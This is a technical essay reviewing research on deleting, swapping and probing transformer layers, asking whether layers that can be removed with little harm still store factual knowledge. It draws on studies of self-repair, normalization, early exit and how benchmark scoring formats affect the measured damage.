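Before the 2024 pruning studies, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on text from the Pile. Only the first layer proved crucial. They describe the increase in loss from deleting any other layer as nearly imperceptible, and they make no exception for the last. Lad and colleagues tested the same model but count the final layers among the sensitive ones. The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures, since average loss can stay steady while some predictions improve and others worsen. The scale of the loss graph may also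 contribute, because deleting the first layer raises the loss so much that any other increase looks small.

Belrose and colleagues were repeating an older experiment on image classifiers. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that residual networks, in which each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, tolerate the loss of single layers, while networks without those additive connections don't. The first layer was exceptionally important in their experiment too. Image classifiers don't store facts such as capitals or dates of birth, yet deleting their layers causes much the same pattern of damage. So the pattern probably comes largely from the additive design, and it would look similar wherever a language model stored its facts.

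Another result from Belrose and colleagues helps to explain why deleting most single layers does little damage. They checked whether each layer of Pythia 6.9B moves the residual stream in a direction that lowers the loss. Every layer did so at least 95% of the time, but only weakly. The cosine between a layer's update and the gradient of the loss never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, although this is far more than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions. When each layer improves the prediction slightly, removing one makes the prediction only slightly worse.

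Deleting a layer by setting its output to zero can exaggerate the layer's importance. This removes the part of the output that varies with the input, which could carry a fact, and also any constant part that later layers have come to rely on. Belrose and colleagues point out that removing such a constant can raise the model's loss considerably even if the constant encodes nothing about the input. In their experiments on single directions in the residual stream, they therefore used the average value instead of zero. Lad and colleagues used zero so that each deletion would match its swap, so some of the damage they measured may come from removing constants rather than information about the input.

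### Why swapping does less harm than deleting

In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers hurt performance less than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, though they say this interpretation needs more experiments.

The comparison also bears on whether deletion can show where facts are stored. The swapped model is the deleted model plus the missing layer's late contribution, so that contribution must have improved the predictions in a way the other layers did not fully supply. Deleting a layer can therefore do little harm even when the layer contributes something useful, which is a reason to doubt that such layers are empty. That contribution could be facts or anything else that helps to predict text.

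Lad and colleagues compared the output of displaced layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B with their usual output and with that of the layers they replaced. Displaced layers mostly still added much the same vector. In the first half of the network, however, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier was even closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. This suggests that neighbouring MLPs there do overlapping work. In the second half, displaced MLPs kept producing their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' output.

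MLPs in the second half therefore look specialized, but the models still tolerated deletions in much of that region, so overlap between neighbouring layers can't be the only reason. Some layers may be dispensable on average because what they add matters for only a minority of tokens.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract one another's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This makes the effect of deleting a single layer harder to interpret. If layer 20 writes something and layer 21 cancels part of it, deleting layer 20 removes only the part that would have survived, provided that layer 21 then has nothing to cancel. Deleting layer 21 leaves in the stream what it would have cancelled, so the resulting damage would be little evidence of what layer 21 stores.

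Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many middle layers at once in Llama-2 and in BERT, an older Google model. Without retraining, they skipped some of these layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them in parallel by giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs. Performance declined gradually in most of these conditions. It fell much faster when they replaced the whole group with copies of a single middle layer, so the layers aren't interchangeable even though their order is flexible. The rearrangements hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning more than on tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of a text.

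Layers that run in parallel can't use one another's output, so whatever a model can still do when its middle layers run this way doesn't depend on a long chain of steps through them. Multi-step arithmetic plausibly needs such a chain, while looking up a single fact might not. The results would then fit a model whose middle layers each hold different facts and can supply them independently, but they would also fit one that looks up facts before the middle layers. The benchmarks weren't designed to separate factual recall from other abilities.

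### The four stages

Lad and colleagues argue that the uneven sensitivity reflects different kinds of work at different depths:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: layers up to about the midpoint build up representations of what those words and names mean in context.
3. Prediction ensembling: later layers turn the representations into candidates for the next token.
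4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress unlikely candidates and settle the final probabilities.

The evidence offered for dividing the network into stages includes maps of centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. The maps show blocks of adjacent layers with similar representations. Neighbouring layers look alike even in untrained networks, so the edges between the blocks are more informative than the similarity within them.

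#### Detokenization

Attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues measured this as the share of each token's attention that goes to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. They also looked for attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, that assemble long words. They compared 16-token sequences ending in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that had no such word at the end. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The last token attended most strongly to the word's first token, which did not happen in the comparison sequences.

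Damage to early layers would impair factual answers if it disrupted this stage. A model can't retrieve a person's birthplace until it has joined the pieces of their name. If deleting a layer prevents this, the model can't retrieve any fact about that person, even if the weights that encode those facts are intact in much later layers. This could explain the damage that Song and colleagues found after removing layers near the input.

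#### Feature engineering

To track meaning across layers, Lad and colleagues used Word-in-Context, a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at that word. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the model and then fell.

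The pattern appeared across model families, but the effect is small. Accuracy for five representative models stays roughly between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%. A peak in a linear probe's accuracy also shows only where a linear classifier can read the information most easily. Later layers could still contain it in another form.

They then used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate residual stream, to see whether the model was already using such features for prediction. They measured how undecided the resulting distribution was by its entropy,

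$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, the entropy of a prediction is 15.6 bits if all tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. The measured entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers. Lad and colleagues infer that the features are present by the middle of the model but do not yet produce a confident prediction.

That inference relies on the logit lens, which is rather unreliable. Belrose and colleagues found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often favoured the input token itself in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. The average final outputs of a very small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The logit lens is unreliable partly because layers represent the same feature differently, while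 the output matrix is suited only to the final layer's representation. High entropy at layer 10 could therefore mean that the model hasn't yet computed an answer, or that the answer is present in a form the output matrix can't decode.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ convert layer $\ell$'s representation into the final layer's form. They are trained so that the lens's output matches the model's own final output instead of the correct next token, which does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. This lens predicted text much better than the logit lens did from the same intermediate layers.

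In one example from Belrose and colleagues, Pythia 12B processed the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and the tuned lens showed very confident predictions at early layers once the model had passed "It was the best of times". They suspect memorization. A famous sentence is an unusually easy case, and reciting it is different from recalling a fact such as the year the book came out. Still, the example shows that memorized material can be available well before the stage at which, on average, a model begins to settle on a token.

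#### Prediction ensembling

From about the middle layer onwards, the entropy of the logit-lens predictions and their divergence from the final output both fell steadily. Lad and colleagues attribute this to prediction neurons, MLP units that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens.

The researchers identified prediction and suppression neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Both types have almost no effect on most tokens, but a prediction neuron greatly raises the scores of a few, while a suppression neuron greatly lowers them. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models and were most common at about 85% of depth. Divergence fell most sharply as prediction neurons became more common.

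The name "ensembling" comes from the idea that many such neurons jointly make a prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues took 32 prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL and trained probes on their activity to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the full model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. If several neurons contribute to the same prediction, deleting a layer that contains some of them may not change it.

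Whether a prediction neuron stores a fact or reads one out depends on what activates it. A neuron that raises the score of "Paris" is part of read-out if it responds to a representation in which an earlier layer has already encoded the answer. If it responds instead to the combination of "France" and "capital", and nothing before it has supplied the answer, then its weights encode the fact. The classification method uses only a neuron's output weights, so it can't distinguish these cases. The third stage could therefore store many facts without contradicting any of the evidence for that stage.

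#### Residual sharpening

Prediction neurons become rarer in the last tenth of the network, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The vectors the MLPs add also get longer towards the end, a sign that the late layers change the output substantially. Lad and colleagues think these layers remove features that are no longer useful and lower the scores of improbable tokens.

They tested the idea by running blocks of five layers with each layer repeated once. Repeating layers in the second half made the final predictions less spread out, and repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark results. Repeating a layer adds no new weights, so the altered models had no facts that the originals lacked. The gain must have come from better read-out of information already there.

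The new name for the stage, residual calibration, fits results from Joshi et al. (2025). They found that, in several open models answering MMLU questions, the later layers adjusted the model's confidence after it had settled on an answer. Changing one small component of the residual stream made confidence match accuracy more closely without lowering accuracy. Deleting layers that mainly adjust confidence would affect the loss on ordinary text but hardly change scores on a test that counts only the top-ranked option. That may be one reason Gromov and colleagues saw loss rise gradually while MMLU scores stayed flat.

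### Facts within the four stages

Lad and colleagues did not test factual recall directly. Their statement that the second stage involves factual information in middle-layer MLPs comes from earlier work on editing models. Their own evidence for this stage, the word-sense probe, concerns information that the model can work out from the input sentence, whereas a fact such as a person's birthplace has to come from the weights. If a probe found the birthplace in the residual stream at layer 15, that would show only that the model had retrieved it by then. The weights responsible could be in any earlier layer.

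The borrowed claim that the middle layers store factual associations also conflicts with the idea that a removable layer contains no facts, because the middle layers are among those a model can best do without, at least one at a time. A layer that stores facts can still be removed with little harm if other layers can supply the same facts, or if it holds only a small share of them. Anyone who accepts the four-stage account as Lad and colleagues present it therefore cannot infer directly from a harmless deletion that the deleted layer held no facts.

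The results could arise even if each layer held only a small share of the facts. Suppose that GPT-2 XL stored each fact in exactly one of its 48 layers and that the facts were spread evenly. Deleting one layer would then erase about 2% of them, and the average score would barely move. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it would erase about 8%. This may also partly explain why the models with more layers seemed more robust, since each deletion removes a smaller fraction of the network. If facts were spread evenly, deleting any of the middle layers would have about the same effect, as the results show, so single-layer deletion doesn't particularly support the view that facts are in the shallow layers.

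The choice of text makes the test even less sensitive. Most tokens in the Pile depend on grammar, common phrases or recent words, and only some require a stored fact. If one token in twenty required a stored fact, and a deletion changed all of those predictions and no others, agreement with the intact model would still be 95%, the top of the reported range. Removing one middle layer is very unlikely to eliminate all factual recall, but the overall agreement rate could not rule that out.

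Lad and colleagues caution that the stages have approximate boundaries, that several may take place within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the aggregate. Belrose and colleagues give a reason to take the last warning seriously. They used the tuned lens to find the layer after which Pythia 12B's preferred answer to each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks stopped changing, and compared it with the point in training after which the model's answer to that question stopped changing. Answers to questions that took longer to learn tended to settle in later layers. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they list, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and was 0.58 on ARC-Easy.

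If the same holds for recalling facts, the damage from deleting a given layer would depend on which facts are tested. The model might retrieve well-known facts by the middle of the network but require later layers for rarer ones. An experiment could test this by deleting layers at different depths and comparing how much each deletion impairs recall of common and rare facts.

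## Why a removable layer may still hold facts

Premise 3 covers only facts that no other layer holds, so a harmless deletion has several possible explanations.

### Four claims about one deletion

Suppose we delete a layer and the test score doesn't change. We might then claim that the layer is:

- **unnecessary**, because the model answers these test questions equally well without it;
- **empty**, because its weights encode no facts;
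- **duplicated**, because it encodes facts that other layers also encode or can supply;
- **needed only for some inputs**, because it alone encodes certain facts, but the test hardly asks about them.

The experiment shows only that the model doesn't need the layer to answer the questions tested. Deleting a layer that held only the birthplaces of minor footballers could leave the model's MMLU score unchanged. The other three claims are competing explanations of the experiment's result.

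Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, use a notation that helps to separate these claims. They treat layers as players on a team. If $u(S)$ is the performance of a model that keeps only the layers in the set $S$, then layer $i$ contributes

$$\Delta_i(S) = u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$$

when it joins that set. Deleting one layer from an intact model measures this contribution for a single $S$, the set of all the other layers. An empty layer would add no facts to any set. A duplicated layer would add none while its duplicate was present, but could add many once the duplicate was gone. In a 32-layer model, there are $2^{31}$ sets that a given layer could join, about 2.1 billion, and a single deletion tests one of them.

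Ding and colleagues estimate the average contribution by testing a sample of cut-down models and training a small network to predict how well others would perform. They aim to compress models and measure performance by perplexity, so their estimates concern text prediction in general rather than facts.

### An illustration with eight layers

A made-up example shows how a layer can hold part of a fact and still be removable. Suppose eight layers each add 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, which is its score before the softmax. The rest of the network gives a wrong answer a logit that is $b$ higher than the right answer's. With $k$ of the eight layers left, the right answer leads by $0.5k - b$, and the model answers correctly as long as this is positive.

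The best wrong answer might have $b = 2.8$ if the model can produce any token in its vocabulary, but only $b = 0.8$ if it has to choose among listed options. The table also gives the loss when only the correct answer and the best wrong one are considered, which is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$.

| Layers deleted | Lead, $b = 2.8$ | Loss, $b = 2.8$ | Lead, $b = 0.8$ | Loss, $b = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
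| 0 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 6 | −1.8 | 1.95 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 7 | −2.3 | 2.40 | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The model stops giving the right answer at the third deletion when the competing answer is stronger, and at the seventh when it is weaker. In both cases, the loss rises from the first deletion onwards, while accuracy on the question changes only once.

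Each of the eight layers holds an equal share of the evidence for the answer. Someone who deleted the two deepest layers and saw no change in accuracy might conclude that the fact was in the other six. Deleting the two shallowest layers instead would equally support the conclusion that it was in the six deepest.

The example can't by itself explain why accuracy on MMLU collapses suddenly. If $b$ were spread evenly between 0 and 4 over many questions, each deletion would make the model get another eighth of them wrong, and accuracy would fall in a straight line. A sudden collapse requires either that most questions have similar margins or that a single failure, such as a breakdown in read-out, affects them all.

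### When later layers make up the loss

In the example, the remaining layers keep adding what they added before. In a real model, deleting a layer changes the input to later layers. Their outputs may change as a result, which can make the damage larger or smaller.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) explains how a network can keep working after a layer is deleted, even if the other layers don't compensate. In a network with additive connections, information can go through each layer or around it, so $n$ layers give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a layer removes half of them. A network without additive connections has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

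"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested the effect of deleting random layers from an image classifier with 54 removable blocks. The error rose smoothly and was still about 0.2 with ten blocks gone. Data can pass through each block or skip it, so deleting ten left only one in 1,024 of the original paths through the network. The paper compares the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Each model in an ensemble may hold a good deal of information, yet the group can work without any one of them. The comparison is loose because the paths share layers, but it shows how a layer could hold facts and still be removable.

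McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation during factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For the attention part and the MLP of each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer:

- The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to that logit.
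- The total effect is how much the logit changes when the part's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers are free to respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement removes the part's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Later parts changed their output in ways that offset the damage, and in the middle layers they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

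McGrath and colleagues identified two causes. In one example, after they disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late MLPs also tend to push down the leading answer, and they pushed it down less when it had less support. A toy model shows why the difference matters. Let a component produce $x$, which normally equals $u$, and let later layers add $f$, so that the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. Consider two versions of $f$:

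$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)} \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

Deleting the component by setting $x$ to zero leaves the output $y$ unchanged in both versions. Under erasure, $y$ was already zero, so the component never affected it. Under self-repair, $y$ equals $u$ before and after the deletion, but the component supplied all of it beforehand. So when a deletion is harmless, the network may always cancel the component's contribution, or it may normally use that contribution but be able to replace it.

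The experiment is better evidence that the model has backup ways to retrieve a fact than that it stores the fact more than once. McGrath and colleagues intervened only at the final token, leaving the vectors at the subject's name intact. A later attention part could retrieve the answer from those vectors even if the weights stored the fact only once. Deleting a whole layer is more drastic because it removes it at every position, including those of the subject's name.

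Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that disabling a head sometimes improved the prediction. Heads also had sizeable direct effects on only a small share of tokens, which suggests that a component may matter only for some inputs.

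Some of what they measured as self-repair doesn't involve any component taking over. The model divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that depends on the stream's length, and disabling a head usually shortens the stream. If the new factor is $S'$ and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$, then with all later components held fixed,

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

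For example, if a token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, disabling the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, a drop less than half the size of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

This rescaling multiplies all the logits by essentially the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. It makes the measured drop in the logit look smaller, but it can't explain why the model stays accurate after a layer is deleted.

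Rushing and Nanda also propose, more speculatively, that several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and leave a signal that it was done, and the others would stay inactive unless that signal was missing. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in heads that copy names, but heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to have such backups. If factual lookup worked this way, a second copy of a fact would be hard to detect, because the layer holding it would normally add nothing.

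Patrawala and colleagues tested how whole layers respond to one another by scaling one layer's contribution before it reached the next. Where the next layer normally opposes that contribution, the opposition grew when they doubled the contribution and weakened roughly in proportion when they shrank it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing vector, especially in the earlier layers, so it supplied some of what was missing. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this effect may be unrelated to the opposition seen in normal use.

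The corrections are also selective. The later layer cancels some directions in the earlier layer's output almost completely and strengthens others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones. They didn't test this idea directly, but if it is right, removing two such layers together would do less damage than their separate effects suggest.

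When Ding and colleagues deleted single layers from a model, removing layer 27 did the least damage, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. But the best pair to delete was 10 and 11, which gave a perplexity of 15.43, compared with 15.45 for 10 and 27. Retesting the layers after the first deletion still led to the worse pair. The difference is less than 0.2%, so it has little practical importance. If layers 10 and 11 had been backups for each other, though, one would expect deleting both to be especially harmful.

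### Poorly trained deep layers

Besides compensation, deep layers may be easy to remove because they learned little in the first place. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly half the layers of modern language models are less effective than expected. They report the problem in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families and attribute it to pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), the usual practice of rescaling the stream before each part of a layer processes it.

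The argument concerns how a layer responds to changes in its input. In simplified form, a layer computes

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + g\!\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. If we treat $\sigma_\ell$ as fixed, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial x^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}\, G_\ell$$

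where $G_\ell$ is the derivative of $g$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\sigma_\ell$ grows, the second term shrinks, and a small change in the layer's input passes through almost unaltered. Sun and colleagues conclude that deep layers with a near-identity derivative contribute hardly anything to training.

The strength of the effect depends on how fast the stream grows. According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the stream's variance can increase exponentially with depth once training has amplified the layers' outputs, much faster than in an untrained network. If the variance grew by 20% at each of 32 layers, it would end up about 340 times as large. $\sigma$ would then be about 18 times as large, and the $1/\sigma_\ell$ factor would fall to about a twentieth of its starting value.

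To limit growth in the residual stream, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* reports that models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters pre-trained better with this scaling than with ordinary Pre-LN, and that the gains carried over to fine-tuning. This experiment is more direct evidence of wasted depth than deleting layers from a finished model, because it changes how the model is trained. But the gains alone don't prove that the deep layers improved, since limiting the growth might help training in other ways.

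A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can still store facts. If a layer added the same vector to every input, its derivative would be exactly the identity, however large the vector was. Similarly, a layer could add strong evidence for "Paris" to any residual stream resembling the one for France's capital, and add nearly the same evidence when that stream changes slightly.

Exponential growth also implies that deep layers keep adding large vectors. If each addition were at right angles to the stream, 20% growth in variance would require a vector about 45% as long as the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports that layer outputs grow with depth in trained models, so deep layers can partly make up for the size of the stream by adding larger vectors.

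Cuts to the deep layers of Llama-2 models that barely affected MMLU scores destroyed most of the models' ability to solve mathematics problems, so the removed layers had learned something useful. Poor training should instead have weakened the deep layers for every kind of task. The removed layers do still seem less effective than expected.

If Sun and colleagues are right, deep layers may well hold fewer facts than shallow ones, and Gromov and colleagues' conclusion would be partly correct. But the cause would be a side effect of normalization rather than some layers specializing in storage and others in reasoning, so a model with a different design might store more facts in its deep layers. To test this, one could train two models that differ only in how they scale their normalized inputs, delete the same deep layers from both, and compare how many facts each still recalls.

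### When a deletion breaks everything

The converse inference, from damage to storage, fails for early layers because deleting them impairs almost everything the model does, not only factual recall.

McGrath and colleagues found that, on factual prompts, disabling parts of early layers had a large total effect on the answer's logit, although those parts added almost nothing to it directly. They affected the logit mainly through later layers. Neither the total effect nor the direct effect shows whether the early parts retrieved a fact or prepared the input for those later layers.

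Ding and colleagues' comparisons include a collapse that reversed without any healing. They removed layers from Llama-2-7B using the ranking method of Men and colleagues:

| Layers removed | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 25.9% |
| 9 | 38.1% |
| 12 | 33.3% |

With six layers removed, the model was almost at chance. With nine removed, it had recovered most of its original margin over guessing. That method ranks the layers once, so the nine should include the original six. Removing three more layers can't have added facts, so the weights left after the first six deletions must still have held enough information to answer many of the questions. Most likely, the six-layer cut gave the next layer a vector it couldn't use, and the nine-layer cut happened to produce a more usable one. This evidence comes from only one model and one ranking method, but unlike the recovery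 of Llama-2-70B after healing, it doesn't depend on premise 4.

### Model size and robustness

Larger models generally withstand the loss of a layer better than smaller ones. This could be because they confine facts to a smaller part of the network, because they contain more redundancy, or just because one layer is a smaller share of the whole.

The eight-layer example can show what happens when only each layer's share changes. Suppose that 16 layers each add 0.25 to the right answer's score, which keeps the total the same. Deleting one layer reduces the lead by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and against the stronger rival the model still answers correctly after four deletions instead of two. But both versions fail once more than 30% of their layers are gone. The deeper model is more robust to a single deletion, even though it has no extra redundancy and the fact is no more localized.

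The Llama-2 models fit this pattern, since performance collapsed at about the same pruning fraction in all three sizes. If facts always occupied a fixed number of layers, say 16, the 80-layer model should have kept working with about 80% of its layers removed. The results don't show whether facts occupy a fixed proportion of the layers or are spread redundantly over all of them.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds that effective depth, broadly the depth a model actually uses, stays at about the same fraction of total depth as models grow. Effective depth didn't increase for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. This suggests that larger models have more spare layers mainly because they have more layers in total.

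### Whether newer models have less spare depth

Most of the deletion results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, looked for spare depth in newer ones using early exit, which reads the answer from an intermediate layer and skips all the later ones. For an exit at layer $\ell$ of $L$, they combine the share of layers saved with a measure of how closely the output at that layer resembles the final output:

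$$A_\ell = \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\tilde{S}_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits, rescaled to 0–1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between similarity and saving. A model's score is the average over all its possible exit layers.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.47 |
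| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues see a decline across model generations. Scores do fall from Llama-2 to Llama-3, but they rise with each generation of Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, scores highest of all. Wei and colleagues also conclude that dense models, which use all their weights for every token, suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception here too, because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

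The score is also hard to interpret as a measure of redundancy. If the score weighted similarity and saving equally and converted a cosine of 0 into 0.5, a 32-layer model whose intermediate logits had no similarity to its final ones would still score about 0.47. The score usually rose with size within model families, which Wei and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy in larger models.

Their comparison of training checkpoints is more informative because it keeps the model's size and design fixed. As Pythia-12B trained, its middle layers became less similar to the final layer, and most of the convergence towards the final layer moved closer to the end of the network. That fits the idea that longer training leaves fewer redundant layers. But a middle layer can differ from the final layer because it represents information in a different form, so lower similarity doesn't establish that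 the later layers hold more facts.

Ding and colleagues' perplexity results agree with the MMLU comparison, which also found Llama-3-8B harder to prune than Llama-2-7B. When they used their own method to choose which layers to remove, and went from removing three of each model's 32 layers to removing twelve, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15 to 38 in Llama-2-7B and from 19 to 305 in Llama-3-8B. The difference was even larger when they used Men and colleagues' ranking, with Llama-3-8B's perplexity exceeding 2,500 after only nine deletions.

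Early exit and deletion can give different estimates of how many layers the same model can do without. Wei and colleagues tested an idealized exit rule that could compare each layer's logits with the final ones before deciding whether to stop. If accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, Llama-2-7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers on MMLU. The test used just 100 questions, so that limit is about one standard error. Men and colleagues deleted 28% of the same model's layers and lost less than 2 points. They kept the last two layers, while early exit skips them and has to read the answer from a vector that those layers haven't prepared for output.

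## Recognising an answer and producing it

The deletion argument assumes that the benchmark measures stored facts. Most of the scores that stayed high after layer removal came from multiple-choice tests, in which a model only has to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones. Several studies have compared these tests with ones in which the model has to write the answer, and the two formats often give very different estimates of the damage.

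### What multiple-choice scoring requires

Suppose the answer is a single token $a$, such as the letter B. Let $z(v)$ be the logit that the model gives to token $v$ at the point where the answer is due, $O$ the set of listed options and $V$ the whole vocabulary. Multiple-choice scoring counts the answer as correct if

$$z(a) > \max_{o \in O,\; o \neq a} z(o)$$

In greedy decoding, the model always writes the token with the highest logit, so it produces the answer only if

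$$z(a) > \max_{v \in V,\; v \neq a} z(v)$$

Every option is also in the vocabulary, so for the same prompt a model that meets the second condition also meets the first. But a model whose most probable next token is nonsense can still pass the multiple-choice test, as long as it ranks the right letter above the other three. As in the eight-layer example, a fact can lose much of its support before the model fails this easier test.

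With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that has stored none of the answers can still score higher by eliminating wrong options. If it eliminates $m$ of them and guesses among the rest, its expected score is $1/(4-m)$, which is 33% for one option and 50% for two. A score of 50% could therefore mean that the model has stored a third of the answers and guesses the others, or that it has stored none but can always eliminate two options. For example, a model that associates both Sydney and Canberra with Australia, without encoding which is the capital, could eliminate Lima and Oslo but would have to guess between the other two.

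If a model keeps its multiple-choice score after layers are deleted, some information about the answers has survived, but the model may no longer be able to produce them without seeing the options. The test's sensitivity to weak traces of knowledge is partly an advantage for locating facts. If a model without its deep layers still chooses correctly far more often than chance, the remaining layers must encode something about the answers.

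### One set of questions, three scoring rules

Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways:

- "Log-likelihood default" chooses the option with the highest likelihood.
- "Log-likelihood continuation" evaluates the probability of the answer as a continuation of the prompt.
- "Generation until" has the model write text until it reaches a final answer.

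Under both likelihood rules, deleting the earliest layers did most of the damage, and deleting most of the others barely mattered. When the models had to generate text, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The benchmark was the same each time, so how important a layer seemed depended on how the researchers collected the answer.

Song and colleagues attribute the extra damage to multi-step reasoning and long-range coherence, which they think require the network's full depth. But they don't specify whether the prompt still listed the options under the generation rule. It probably did, since many MMLU questions include the words "Which of the following" and make no sense without the options. If so, the model could still choose from a list, and its failures may have come from writing answers that the scoring program couldn't use. For example, a model that named the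 right option and then rambled might get no credit.

The drops in performance on generated answers are poor evidence that the middle and deep layers store the facts. With the same layer missing, the models still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones about as often as before, so they could still use much of the relevant information. The deletions had made it harder for them to turn that information into a written answer.

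The flat likelihood scores are also only weak evidence that those layers hold no facts, because losing one layer's share of the facts might barely lower the score.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

Song and colleagues claim that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, based partly on a key–value lookup task that they describe as retrieval from stored memory. In the usual form of the task, however, the prompt contains the keys and values, so the model finds the answer in its context rather than recalling it from its weights. Llama-3.1-8B still did this almost perfectly when any layer beyond the first few was deleted.

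In an older model, Llama-1 7B, deleting either of the first two layers cut accuracy by up to 0.6, but deleting some middle layers, particularly layers 8 and 10, also did noticeable damage. Disabling the attention heads in layer 8 one at a time showed that a few of them each affected accuracy by up to 0.05. Disabling heads in layer 10 had a similar but weaker effect. Song and colleagues, who ran these tests, conclude that retrieval depends on a small number of specialized heads. This fits attention's role in moving information between positions, but it provides little evidence about where the weights encode facts that aren't in the prompt.

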